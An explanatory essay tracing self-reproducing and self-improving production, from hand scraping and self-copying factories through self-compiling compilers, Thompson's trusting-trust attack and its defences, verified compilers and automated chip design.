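Machines will probably take over some of this work soon. Engineers now use AI coding agents to repair the kind of software that used to lock up a cell, and robots with better vision could clear chips and change inserts. It is harder to predict how many rarer problems would remain. If a person has to fix each new fault only once, because every cell then gets the fix, the human work per cell falls over time, but the total falls only if the rate of new faults per cell drops faster than the number of cells grows.

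Variation between parts causes similar trouble earlier in the process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* notes that people still grind the excess metal off castings, in heat, noise and harmful dust, because every casting comes out slightly different and a robot with fixed instructions can't adjust.

### Why people still scrape

Some makers of very accurate machine tools still finish the sliding surfaces with hand scrapers, the tool that Whitworth used to flatten plates in sets of three. Okuma, a Japanese maker, does this wherever two surfaces of a machine mate. That involves six or more components per machine, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design.

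According to Today's Machining World, a casting can change shape once a worker releases it from the clamps that held it for machining. A surface that was ground flat may then no longer be flat, and no two castings change in quite the same way. A mechanical process depends on predictable results, so Okuma relies on people who can see and feel where each casting needs scraping.

Scraped surfaces also slide better. Two perfectly flat metal surfaces can stick together. MTDCNC's *Turcite's Role in Precision Machining* (2026) mentions this problem and describes how another Japanese maker, Nakamura-Tome, bonds a plastic lining to its machines' slideways and scrapes the lining by hand. The scraper leaves shallow hollows, which can hold oil.

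Not all manufacturers do handwork, and those that do have an interest in presenting it as a mark of quality. MoldMaking Technology's *The Benefits of Hand Scraping* reports that hand scraping has become less common as makers have learned to control their processes better and build stiffer machines.

Machines can now produce a scraped surface, at least in demonstrations. Nikon measured a surface that a craftsman had scraped and used a laser to reproduce its hollows on an iron plate to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The company says scraping takes at least ten years to master. But the laser copied a pattern from a finished surface, and the difficult part of scraping is deciding where a particular casting is too high.

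*Design and experimental research of a novel automatic scraping machine* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) went further by combining a camera and a three-dimensional measuring system with a small milling cutter that imitates the scraper's marks. Okuma's argument, which is strong against a machine that makes the same cuts on every casting, is much weaker against one that measures each casting first. Modern Machine Shop also warns that imitating scraping by grinding or machining can make the metal expand, contract and flex, and distort it later. An automatic scraper therefore has to produce a surface that is still flat after months of use. If it can, makers who keep their hand scrapers will do so because of cost or reputation.

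### A factory that copies itself

All of these factories take in parts and materials from elsewhere. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build a complete copy of itself, given a plentiful stock of simple parts. His design had a constructor that could build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicated descriptions, and a controller. The controller gives the constructor a description of the whole machine, and the constructor builds a new machine from it. Then the copier duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now copy itself in the same way.

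The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy without interpreting it. Otherwise the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann took the stock of parts for granted, but participants in a 1980 NASA study tried to include making them. They sketched a factory on the Moon that would grow from a seed of about 100 tonnes by mining lunar soil, refining it, and making parts to expand itself. Rockets would still bring a few things from Earth that were too hard to make on the Moon, such as microchips. Engineers call these imports "vitamins", after the nutrients a body needs but can't make.

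No single machine in a factory like this has to be able to copy itself, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes the same point about automatic factories. A lathe, a furnace and a robot arm may together be able to make all three, even if none of them can make another of its kind alone.

Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005 to build a desktop 3D printer that could copy itself. The first model could print about half of its own parts in plastic, not counting nuts and bolts. Its owner had to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods and bearings, and assemble the new printer by hand.

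The share of its own parts that a system can make is its closure fraction, c, which people may measure by mass or by number of parts. If the system builds new machines with a total mass M, it makes cM itself and imports (1 − c)M. The mass of machinery per tonne of imports is therefore

M / ((1 − c)M) = 1 / (1 − c)

At 90% closure, a tonne of imported parts is enough to build 10 tonnes of machinery. At 96% it is enough for 25 tonnes, and at 99% for 100. The last few percentage points matter most, because going from 96% to 99% multiplies the output by four. The formula for output per tonne of imports is the same as the limit in Amdahl's law, with imported parts taking the place of the work that machines don't speed up.

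Imports also limit how fast such a system can grow. At 96% closure, each copy of a 100-tonne lunar factory needs 4 tonnes from Earth. If rockets deliver 40 tonnes a year, the Moon gains at most ten factories a year, however many it already has. The number of factories can keep doubling only if deliveries keep doubling or the factories make a larger share of their own parts.

Closure by mass can be misleading because the parts that must still be imported are often light and expensive. One engineer designed a self-copying machine shop, a metal box a metre on each side, full of small machine tools and robot arms. It would weigh about 50 kilograms and be mostly steel. Once later copies had built a steel mill, each new shop would need only about a kilogram of imports, so closure would be 98% by mass. But that kilogram includes all the electronics. If it accounted for half the cost of the shop,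 closure by cost would be 50%, and a dollar of imports would support only two dollars' worth of machinery.

Chips are the hardest of these parts to make internally, because they require pure chemicals, very clean rooms and equipment far more precise than anything in a machine shop. Motors need copper wire, insulation and thin sheets of special steel, and many need permanent magnets. Ball bearings need hard steel, ground very accurately. Tungsten carbide for cutting edges, dies for drawing wire and linings for furnaces each require a separate process, and the equipment for each process needs parts too. A designer can avoid some of these requirements by accepting a worse machine. Shafts can run on a film of pressurized oil instead of ball bearings, and hydraulic cylinders can replace most of the large motors, though these waste more energy.

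The closure fraction also depends on what counts as the system. A RepRap's motors are imports, but FANUC makes its own motors, controllers and controller cabinets, and buys other parts from suppliers. The world economy as a whole has 100% closure because it has nowhere else to import from. The fraction covers only parts, not work, so a printer that could print all its components would reach 100% but still need a person to assemble the next one.

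## What does a compiler gain by compiling itself?

A compiler running on a computer can produce its entire successor. A program can be copied with almost no effort, and it has no physical parts, such as castings or bearings, for people to supply and assemble.

*A history of compilers* (Sestoft, 2014) shows how the compiler Clang translates a two-line loop that adds up the square roots of a list of numbers. Without optimization, each pass through the loop takes 15 processor instructions. They fetch the counter from memory, check it against the length of the list, work out where the next number is, call a square-root routine, add the result to the total and store everything again. With optimization, Clang uses only six. It keeps the total and the counter in registers, the processor's small and very fast internal stores, steps along the list instead of recalculating each position, and uses the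 processor's own square-root instruction.

A compiler's own source code is full of loops like this, so a compiler written in the language it translates can speed itself up in the same way.

### Getting the first one

A language's first compiler has no earlier compiler to translate it, so programmers must write it in an older language, translate it into machine instructions by hand, or run it in an interpreter, a program that carries out source code without translating it first.

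In 1958, programmers at the US Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego were developing a language called NELIAC for a new computer, the Countess. They first wrote a simplified compiler in assembly language, in which a programmer writes out each machine instruction. Then they wrote the compiler again in NELIAC and used the simplified one to translate it. They had the resulting compiler translate its own source code, after which they no longer needed the assembly-language version.

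People often call NELIAC the first compiler to compile itself, but Sestoft, who dates the NELIAC version to 1959, lists some earlier candidates. In 1951, Corrado Böhm described a compiler in its own language, but nobody built the machine it was for.

The Navy laboratory had several kinds of computer and expected more. According to a 1964 account quoted in the Computer History Museum's *ALGOL 58 implementations and dialects*, its programmers wrote the compiler in its own language partly so that they could use one computer to make a compiler for another. *Compilation for two computers with NELIAC* (Masterson, 1960) describes how this worked for the CDC 1604. The programmers changed the part of the compiler's source that chose machine instructions so that it chose them for the 1604. The existing compiler on the Countess translated this source into a program that still ran on the Countess but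 produced code for the 1604. They then used that program to translate the same source again, which gave them a compiler that ran on the 1604 without anyone having to write a new seed for it.

Moving the NELIAC compiler to a new machine still took up to six months of one person's work, according to its co-designer, Huskey (1962), in *Machine Independence in Compiling*. The move to the Datatron 220 required some extra work by hand because that computer stored decimal digits and gave programs no access to individual bits.

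Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for LISP in LISP. They ran it in MIT's existing LISP interpreter and gave it its own definition to translate, which produced a machine-code version of the compiler. Their memo, quoted in the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family*, calls it "the first compiler that has ever compiled itself by being executed interpretively".

The memo also estimates that compiled code would run about 40 times as fast as interpreted code. Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler* explains that the gain could be this large because the interpreter was not very efficient. If the interpreted compiler took 40 minutes to translate itself, the compiled one would take about a minute. Repeating the translation would take another minute and produce the same compiler.

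An earlier group at MIT had missed this gain. A LISP compiler that has compiled itself no longer runs in the interpreter, and its speed depends on how good its own output is. According to Blair's *The Structure of the Lisp Compiler*, Robert Brayton started a LISP compiler in assembly language in 1957 and had it working by 1960. Meanwhile, Klim Maling wrote one in LISP, which the group apparently dropped because they thought Brayton's would obviously be faster. Brayton then left, and the others had trouble maintaining his program.

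### Mistakes in the seed

Maudslay's lathe copied the errors in its lead screw into every screw it cut. A compiler's seed, the program used to build its first version, can be crude without passing that crudeness on to later versions.

In 1962 Dewey Val Schorre published META II, a small language for writing compilers, with a compiler for it written in META II. He made the first working version by translating that compiler by hand, trying to write exactly what it would have produced. He forgot one redundant instruction, so the first version produced by machine differed slightly from his. When that version compiled the same source, it reproduced itself exactly. His omission disappeared because the hand-translated version generated its output from the source, not by copying its own code. A mistake that changed what the hand-translated version did might have survived.

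Long's *META II* describes how he repeated the exercise in 2012 with a different seed. He wrote his first translator in Python, which did not exist in 1962, and took several detours before rebuilding Schorre's system. The versions built through Python and through META II gave identical output.

### Three builds and a comparison

GCC is a free compiler that builds much of the software on Linux computers. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, one command builds GCC three times by default. The compiler already on the computer translates the new GCC source into a program called stage 1. Stage 1 translates the same source into stage 2, and stage 2 translates it into stage 3. The files from stages 2 and 3 should match.

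Suppose the new source contains an optimization that cuts the running time of compiled programs by 20%, and that applying it takes no extra time. If someone times each stage on the same job, translating the GCC source, the results might be

- stage 1: 100 seconds
- stage 2: 80 seconds
- stage 3: 80 seconds

Stage 1 applies the new optimization to whatever it translates, but its own machine code came from the old compiler, which lacked that optimization. Stage 2 is faster because stage 1 optimized it. Stage 3 is no faster than stage 2 because it is the same program.

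To see why, call the new source S and the old compiler c₀, and write c₀(S) for the file that c₀ produces from S. Then

c₁ = c₀(S), c₂ = c₁(S), c₃ = c₂(S)

Stages 1 and 2 are both translations of S. If both translations are correct, the two programs must produce the same output from the same input, though one runs faster. So c₁(S) = c₂(S), which means that c₂ = c₃, and every further round will return the same file.

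This is the fixed point, and the compiler reaches it after one round of improvement. Yampolskiy's illustration, in which a first gain of 20% is followed by a second of 3%, slightly overstates the second gain. For an ordinary compiler the second gain is exactly zero, however large the first was. Eliezer Yudkowsky has also used the compiler as an example of self-improvement that stops.

A compiler whose output depends on its speed is an exception. Suppose it searches for better instruction sequences until a time limit runs out. A faster version would search further in the same time and might find a better sequence, which would make the next version faster still. But the same source would then produce different files on different computers, and programmers generally want the same result every time. Even this loop would stop once the search had found every improvement it could.

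The comparison at the end of the build is useful mainly as a test. According to GCC's installation guide, if stages 2 and 3 differ, stage 2 has probably compiled GCC incorrectly, which may be a serious bug. On a few systems the files always differ for unrelated reasons, so the comparison is meaningless there. Building GCC exercises much of the compiler, and the programmers get this test without writing a separate one. But the comparison only shows that the compiler is consistent, not that the new version is better than the old one. It also passes if every stage contains the same fault, including one planted deliberately.

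GCC's developers got a little more speed by having the compiler collect data while it compiles itself. In a special build, it counts how often each part of its own code runs, and a final pass uses those counts to arrange the code better. In experiments with the old version 3.3, this made compiling C programs about 7% faster. Doing it again would add little, because the new compiler follows the same steps as the old one and would record much the same counts.

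### A program that produces compilers

In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura found a more thorough form of self-application. It uses a specializer, a program that takes another program and part of that program's input, and returns a shorter program that needs only the rest of the input. Given a program that raises x to the power n, and the value n = 3, a specializer returns a program that calculates x × x × x without the loop that counted up to n.

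An interpreter takes two inputs, a source program and the data for that program. If the source program is always the same, the specializer can read it in advance and produce a program that handles only the data. This new program is a compiled version of the source. The technique is called partial evaluation, and Sestoft describes it as roughly a way to get from an interpreter to a compiler.

The specializer is also a program with two inputs, so it can specialize itself. Writing spec(program, known input) for its result, Futamura's three projections are

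spec(interpreter, source) = a compiled program

spec(spec, interpreter) = a compiler

spec(spec, spec) = a compiler generator

On the second line, the specializer produces a copy of itself that works only on one interpreter. That copy turns any source program into a compiled version, so it is a compiler for the interpreter's language. On the third line, the specializer produces a copy of itself that only specializes specializers. That copy turns an interpreter for any language into a compiler for that language.

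Putting these equations into practice took computer scientists more than a decade, because they needed a specializer simple enough to process itself and powerful enough to give a useful result. Neil Jones and two colleagues in Copenhagen built one in the mid-1980s.

It is tempting to look for a fourth projection that would produce something stronger still. Call the compiler generator G. By its definition, G turns any program x into spec(spec, x). If x is the specializer itself, then

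G(spec) = spec(spec, spec) = G

So the generator reproduces itself, and this loop also ends in a fixed point. Self-application saves time by doing once the work that the interpreter or specializer would otherwise repeat on every run, but it adds no way of simplifying programs that the specializer didn't already have.

### Where the improvements came from

Compilers got much better, but people had to change the source. According to Blair, the LISP compiler kept developing because programmers refined the language, moved the system to new computers, corrected bugs and wanted better optimization.

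IBM's first FORTRAN compiler, which took about 18 years of combined staff time, already contained several important optimizations in 1957. For example, if a formula used the same subexpression twice, the compiler could calculate it once and reuse the result. That year, Andrei Ershov in the Soviet Union independently invented a fast way to find such repetitions. He and a colleague later treated the allocation of memory and registers as a problem of colouring a graph, in which values needed at the same time must get different colours. Around 1970, Frances Allen and John Cocke at IBM worked out how to analyse all the paths a program might take, so that a compiler could determine which changes were safe. Once somebody had programmed one of these ideas into a compiler, the compiler could apply it to its own code, but people had to come up with each idea.

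Programmers developing a new language can also use its new features to improve its compiler. They first extend the compiler to translate a new feature, writing the extension with only the old features. Once they have compiled this version, they can use the new feature in the compiler's own source, which makes the next version easier to write.

Long describes a longer chain of this kind. Christopher Strachey's macro generator, a program for expanding abbreviations, had only 250 machine instructions, but that was enough for Martin Richards to implement the language BCPL with it. BCPL later inspired Ken Thompson's B, which led to C. At each step, the older tool reduced the work people had to do to build the next one. This may well count as compounding when measured in programmers' hours, but every round still needed programmers.

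Around 1998 Todd Proebsting, then at Microsoft Research, roughly estimated how much compiler optimization had sped up programs. He assumed that turning on a good compiler's optimizations made typical programs about four times as fast, and that researchers had been working on them for 36 years. On those assumptions, compiler research had doubled program speed every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. People came to call this 18-year doubling Proebsting's law, half as a joke. Hardware was then getting faster by roughly 60% a year.

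The estimate is crude, because a modern compiler with its optimizations turned off is not the same as a compiler from 1960. The estimate also leaves out what good compilers made possible, such as writing large systems in high-level languages without much loss of speed, and processors with simple instructions that rely on a compiler to arrange them well. But later evidence does not suggest that 4% was too low. In 2022 the programmer Arseny Kapoulkine compared versions of LLVM, the system behind Clang, from about ten years apart. The newer one produced code that ran generally 10% to 20% faster, or 1% to 2% a year, but took about twice as long to compile it.

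So a compiler can get better for most of its users while getting slower at compiling itself. The NELIAC team had made the opposite choice, accepting slower programs if necessary in return for very fast compilation. A loop that selected only for fast self-compilation would favor compilers that optimize less, and people have to decide how to trade compilation speed against the speed of the compiled programs.

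### A compiler written by agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, describes an experiment in which AI agents did most of the programming. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini set 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. The copies had no internet access, though the model had presumably seen plenty of compiler code in training.

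Each agent ran in a loop. It claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, so that two agents would not do the same work. It then wrote and tested its changes, merged them with the other agents' changes and released the task. Each new session had no memory of earlier ones and relied on the notes they had left. No agent was in charge, and most picked the next obvious problem. Carlini gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or making the compiled code run faster.

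The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a notoriously hard one from GCC.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes a project that still relied on human work. Carlini chose the goal and some of the design, and put most of his effort into the tests. He found test suites, watched for mistakes the agents were making and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter checks on every change. He warns that if the tests are not nearly perfect, the agents will solve the wrong problem.

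Carlini also supplied GCC as a reference. Compiling the kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. To solve this, Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, an agent could switch more files to GCC until it had narrowed down the fault. This let different agents look for different bugs in different files. The method depended on GCC already working, and people had spent decades improving it.

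Even with every optimization on, the new compiler produced slower code than GCC did with every optimization off, and it could not build every project. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. On one processor family, Linux starts with a piece of code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took more than 60, so it called GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed.

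Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), one of Lattner's points is that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

The agents wrote this compiler in Rust, and it translates only C, so it can't compile itself. Self-compilation would have contributed little anyway. The agents wrote the changes to the source, a step missing from the older loop. Carlini has given the same task to each model in the Claude 4 series. The earliest could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but failed on real large projects. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The compilers improved because Anthropic had trained better models, and none of the compilers contributed to that training.

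## Why does a self-compiling compiler need an outside check?

GCC's three-stage build ends by checking that the compiler has reached a fixed point, but the same source code can have more than one. Let S be the source and c a correct translation of it. Running c on S gives c again. Now suppose somebody has tampered with the executable, the translated file that the computer actually runs, and that the altered compiler f also reproduces itself when it translates S:

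c(S) = c, f(S) = f

If programmers start from the faulty executable f, every round of compiling produces f again, so the comparison passes every time. They won't find the fault by reading the source code S, because it exists only in the executable, and each executable compiles it into the next.

Ken Thompson made this problem famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He had planted such a fault in a C compiler to show it was possible. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and warned that such faults are harder to detect the closer they are to the hardware. He credited the idea to an Air Force study of the security of Multics, an early operating system, but couldn't give a proper reference. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had published that study in 1974.

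Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. Taken literally, that rules out almost all computing, so people need a way to check code that others wrote.

Recompiling the compiler with itself only reproduces the fault. Testing is unlikely to reveal a fault that acts on only a few inputs. People could in principle compare the executable with the source by hand, but modern compilers are far too large and change too often for this to be practical.

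### A second compiler

A machinist with two surface plates that fit each other needs a third plate to tell whether both are curved. Wheeler (2009) worked out a similar test for compilers in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Henry Spencer had proposed the idea in a few sentences online in 1998.

Let x be the executable under test and S its supposed source. The tester picks an independent compiler t that can translate S, and compiles twice:

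d₁ = t(S), d₂ = d₁(S)

The tester then checks whether d₂ and x are identical, bit for bit.

The first result, d₁, will almost certainly differ from x, because t generates different machine instructions. But if x is unaltered, d₁ and x are both translations of S, so they should produce the same file when each translates S, as GCC's first two stages do. An unaltered x therefore equals d₂. If x is the altered compiler f, d₂ is the clean compiler c, so x and d₂ don't match.

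Sometimes a different compiler, often an older version, produced x. In that case, the tester uses t to compile that compiler's source, then uses the result to compile S.

The tester must have good reason to believe that t contains nothing that would affect this particular job. The tester needs the same confidence in the computer, the program that compares the files, and the way the tester obtained them. The compiler t must also interpret the language as S requires, including any nonstandard extensions. However, it can be slow and lack most of the features of a commercial compiler, and it could even contain malicious code, so long as that code doesn't affect the result.

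The compiler must also be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler found that a small C compiler called tcc was not, because it used a value that had never been set. He recommends first repeating the process that supposedly produced x, as a control. If that doesn't give x, the tester doesn't yet control everything that affects the result.

If the assumptions hold and the files match, x corresponds to S. Wheeler proved this with an automated theorem prover and had a separate program check the proof. He also proved that, under suitable conditions, the files will always match if the compiler hasn't been tampered with, so a mismatch means that at least one condition is false. It doesn't show which one, and the cause may be something other than tampering.

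This happened when Wheeler tested GCC 3.0.4 with Intel's C compiler as t. The files didn't match, even after he had dealt with some differences in how the two builds were set up. After a long search, he found that GCC's build, contrary to its documentation, did not recompile everything at each stage. It copied one library from the first stage into the second, so the finished compiler still contained code produced by whichever compiler had started the build. A note elsewhere in the documentation said that fixing this had "long been on the to-do list". Once Wheeler corrected the build, the files were identical.

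Independently written programs can still share mistakes, which might seem to weaken Wheeler's test. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had several programmers write programs to the same specification, and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. (AI systems that audit each other's research might share mistakes in this way too.) Wheeler replies that his test uses only one input, the compiler's source, and that two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same elaborate tampering by accident. I think he is right about tampering, but the test could still miss an ordinary bug, because the files can match if t and x mistranslate the same line of S in the same way.

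Even if people trust t, it may be too slow or too limited for ordinary work. If everybody relied on t alone, an attacker would only have to tamper with t. With double compilation, an attacker has to make the same change to both compilers without knowing which one the tester will choose as t. The tester can choose t after the attack, or write a new compiler and keep it secret.

### A seed that people can read

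Another defence is to replace the large inherited executable with one small enough for a person to check. Supporters of bootstrappable builds want to build every program from source, starting from such a seed.

GNU Guix, a system for building and installing free software, started from about 250 megabytes of ready-made executables. In 2019 Guix removed GCC and its companion tools from this seed, reducing it to about 120 megabytes. The next year it removed the command shell and other standard utilities, reducing the seed to about 60 megabytes. In January 2021, *wip-full-source-bootstrap* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2021) announced a first working version of a chain of builds that starts from 357 bytes. Guix adopted it in 2023.

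The 357-byte program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments, and writes the byte each pair stands for. Its own source is a text file of these pairs, with comments explaining each instruction. For example, the digits 58 stand for an instruction that takes a value off the processor's stack. A patient person could check all 714 digits against the processor's manual. They could also convert the text with two ordinary command-line tools and get the same file, which is a small version of Wheeler's test. Because the text and the executable match directly, Guix counts the executable as source.

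Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes the rest of the chain. The computer uses hex0 to build hex1, then hex2 and M0, which let programmers use names instead of numbers for positions and instructions. A few steps later, it builds M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple part of C. M2-Planet builds Mes, a Scheme interpreter written in about 5,000 lines of C, which comes with a C compiler written in Scheme. Mes and its compiler can build tcc, which leads to GCC 2.95.3, then GCC 4.9.4, and eventually more than 22,000 packages.

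When Guix adopted this chain, people still had to trust more than the 357-byte seed, because a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes ran the first builds. The chain worked only on x86 processors, and the Linux kernel remained an open problem.

Compiler developers had also made the chain harder to build. Since version 4.8, released in 2013, GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build it, so the chain has to go through older versions written in C. Those versions don't support RISC-V, a newer processor design, and the first version that does already needs C++. The programmer Ekaitz Zarraga therefore adapted the RISC-V support from later versions to work in GCC 4.6.5. GCC's developers always had a recent compiler, so they had no reason to notice the difficulty in their own work.

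Even if the seed is readable, people may not have read the rest of the chain. It includes the source of several old compilers, and a fault in any of them could affect everything built later. But people can search that source for faults, and a compiler built this way could serve as t in Wheeler's test.

### Proving that the translation is right

Both defences connect an executable to its source, but neither shows that the source is correct. The developers of a verified compiler write a mathematical proof that its output behaves as the input program should, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step.

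The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for most of C. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain its theorem in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. If CompCert succeeds in translating a program, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the C program. The theorem does not cover speed, or whether the C program does what its author wanted.

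Parts of the compiler also lie outside the proof. Unverified code handles much of the translation from the text of a C program to the mathematical form used in the proof. More unverified code prints the compiled result as assembly language, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into an executable. People also have to trust the proof assistant, Coq, which has had about one critical bug a year.

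Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs found in CompCert and two variants of it. None were in the verified parts, and most were in the last steps, where the compiler expands and prints instructions. In one variant, the printing code wrote "and" where the verified part had chosen "nand", which gives the opposite answer. Randomly generated test programs exposed the mistake. Monniaux and Boulmé suspect that academics pay too much attention to the foundations of the proof assistant, and that systematically testing the printing code would prevent more errors.

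Framatome uses CompCert in safety systems for nuclear power plants. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, a code generator turns it into C, and CompCert compiles the C. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes an automatic verifier that runs between the code generator and CompCert. It checks that every block and connection in the diagram appears in the C code, with nothing added, and that the blocks run in a permissible order. CompCert starts only if the verifier succeeds. Framatome forbids people to intervene once the diagram is finished. It also requires that the verifier share no source code with the generator, because a shared fault could make the verifier miss the generator's errors.

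CakeML, a compiler for a language close to Standard ML, compiles itself, whereas CompCert does not because its developers wrote it mostly in Coq's own language. Kumar (2016) explains in *Self-compilation and self-verification* how CakeML's developers first defined the compiler as a mathematical function in the proof assistant HOL4 and proved it correct. HOL4 then translated the function into a CakeML program, with a proof that the two behave alike. Finally, HOL4 applied the compiler function to that program, step by step within its logic, which produced machine code and a theorem about that exact code. CakeML now produces code for six processor architectures, and the developers of Pancake, a language for device drivers, reuse its verified later stages in their own compiler.

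Kumar presents this as an answer to Thompson. No earlier compiler executable translated CakeML, so none could pass on a fault. An attacker would have to tamper with HOL4 instead. Users also have to trust the processor, the operating system, and about 30 lines of C startup code, which an ordinary compiler translates.

*Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that if a proof assistant were used to verify itself, a bug in it might let it prove that it has no bug. CakeML had not closed this loop anyway because, according to *Metamath Zero* (2019), it could not compile the HOL4 proof assistant, and the simpler assistant it could compile was unable to handle much of the compiler's correctness proof. Kumar again relies on an independent reference, proposing that a different proof assistant check the finished proofs, though he admits that they are so large that this would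 need better tools.

### The part that people have to read

Kumar distinguishes whether the proof is valid from whether "we prove[d] the right thing". A proof assistant can settle the first question, but somebody has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it to decide whether they describe the real language and processor.

Monniaux and Boulmé give an example of a valid proof about an inaccurate model. One processor has an instruction that returns 0 when a program tries to read from an invalid address. Developers of a CompCert variant copied this rule from the manual into their model of the processor, and Coq accepted the proofs. But in the model, an address just past the end of a block of data was invalid, while the real processor allowed access to the whole surrounding page of memory and would return whatever was there. The developers corrected the model by replacing 0 with an undefined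 value. Coq could not have found this mistake, because it checks proofs about the model and not whether the model matches the processor.

Specifications can also disagree with each other. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, argued against compiling it with CompCert. His team's proofs used a different logic from CompCert's, and he couldn't be certain that the two projects gave C the same meaning. He preferred to compile the kernel with GCC and then check the result against the source.

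### Who gets to check

Computers can do all the compiling and comparing in these defences, so the checks add little human work to each round. People choose the independent compiler or proof assistant, and they need permission to inspect what they are checking.

Wheeler's test requires the source code of both the compiler and its parent, so it is easiest to use on open-source software. He suggests that most users leave the work to organizations they trust, which could publish a digital fingerprint of each executable that passed. Such an organization could test proprietary compilers too, if their owners let it see the source. It would need to repeat the test for every release, because a match applies only to the executable tested. The developers would also have to record exactly how they built each version, which many don't do.

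Wheeler thinks the method could work for computer chips, but it would be much harder to apply. Comparing chips is less clear-cut than comparing files, because working chips of the same design differ in small defects, so inspecting them under a microscope could produce many false alarms. A chip's designers may not know exactly what it should look like, because manufacturers sometimes adjust the layout and bar the designers by contract from seeing the changes.

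## How far do computers design their own chips?

A chip design is a computer file until it reaches the factory, so computers could in principle do all the work up to that point. They now do most of the detailed work, which people did almost entirely by hand around 1970.

To design a chip, architects first decide what it should do, divide it into blocks such as memories and arithmetic units, and settle how the blocks exchange data. Engineers then describe each block in register-transfer-level code (RTL), which specifies what a circuit computes and stores on each tick of the chip's clock. For a counter, one line of RTL might add one to a stored number at every tick. The next step turns the code into logic gates, tiny circuits that perform operations such as AND and NOT. Each gate then needs a place on the chip and wires to other gates. Throughout the process, engineers check that the design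 still does what the architects wanted, runs fast enough and follows the factory's rules about widths and gaps. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out.

### From red film to software

Intel's 4004, a microprocessor released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Federico Faggin and a few colleagues worked out its circuits and drew the layout by hand, hundreds of times larger than the chip. They cut the outlines into sheets of red film called rubylith, peeled away the unwanted film and checked the result by eye. A mask shop then shrank the sheets photographically to make the masks for printing the pattern on silicon.

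Computers took over the steps of this chain at different times, and circuit simulation was one of the early ones. Engineers had often tested a design by building a trial circuit from separate components, which didn't behave quite like the same circuit on a chip. In 1973 Laurence Nagel and Donald Pederson at Berkeley released SPICE, a program that predicts the voltages in a circuit before anyone builds it. The currents flowing into any junction must add up to zero, so SPICE starts with estimated voltages and corrects them until the currents balance. It then repeats the calculation for the next tiny step of time.

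Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox made layout easier with a set of rules. Their 1980 textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, gave minimum widths and gaps as multiples of a single length, λ. A metal wire had to be at least 3λ wide, which was 9 micrometres in a factory where λ was 3 micrometres. When the factory reduced λ to 2 micrometres, the same drawing could shrink to match. Designers no longer needed to know much about the factory. In 1979, students at about a dozen universities sent designs over a computer network to a shared production run and got chips back about a month later.

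Computers took over placement and wiring gradually, starting with chips that had very regular layouts. In 1983 three IBM researchers published a method called simulated annealing, which programmers soon used for placement. The program swaps two gates and works out the change in total wire length, ΔL. It keeps any swap that shortens the wires. If a swap lengthens them, the program keeps it with probability

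e^(−ΔL/T)

where T is a "temperature" that the program slowly lowers. When T is 10, a swap that adds 5 units of wire survives 61% of the time, and when T is 1, less than 1% of the time. So early in the run the program can get out of a mediocre arrangement that no single swap would improve.

Engineers chose the gates themselves until the 1980s. Late in that decade, the software company Synopsys began selling synthesis programs, which translate RTL into gates and simplify them. If the code specifies (a AND b) OR (a AND c), the program can build a AND (b OR c), which needs two gates instead of three. An optimizing compiler does much the same for software.

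Companies mostly used these tools to design larger chips. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. A person drawing one transistor a minute, day and night, would need about 400,000 years to draw them all. Engineers who once drew transistors moved on to writing RTL, choosing architectures and checking the results. According to Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) in *Design Conductor*, a leading chip still takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months to design and costs more than $400 million. They work for Verkor, which builds AI agents to reduce that time and cost, so they have an interest in making conventional design look expensive.

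### Checking became the main job

A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years, and an adder is one of the simpler parts of a processor.

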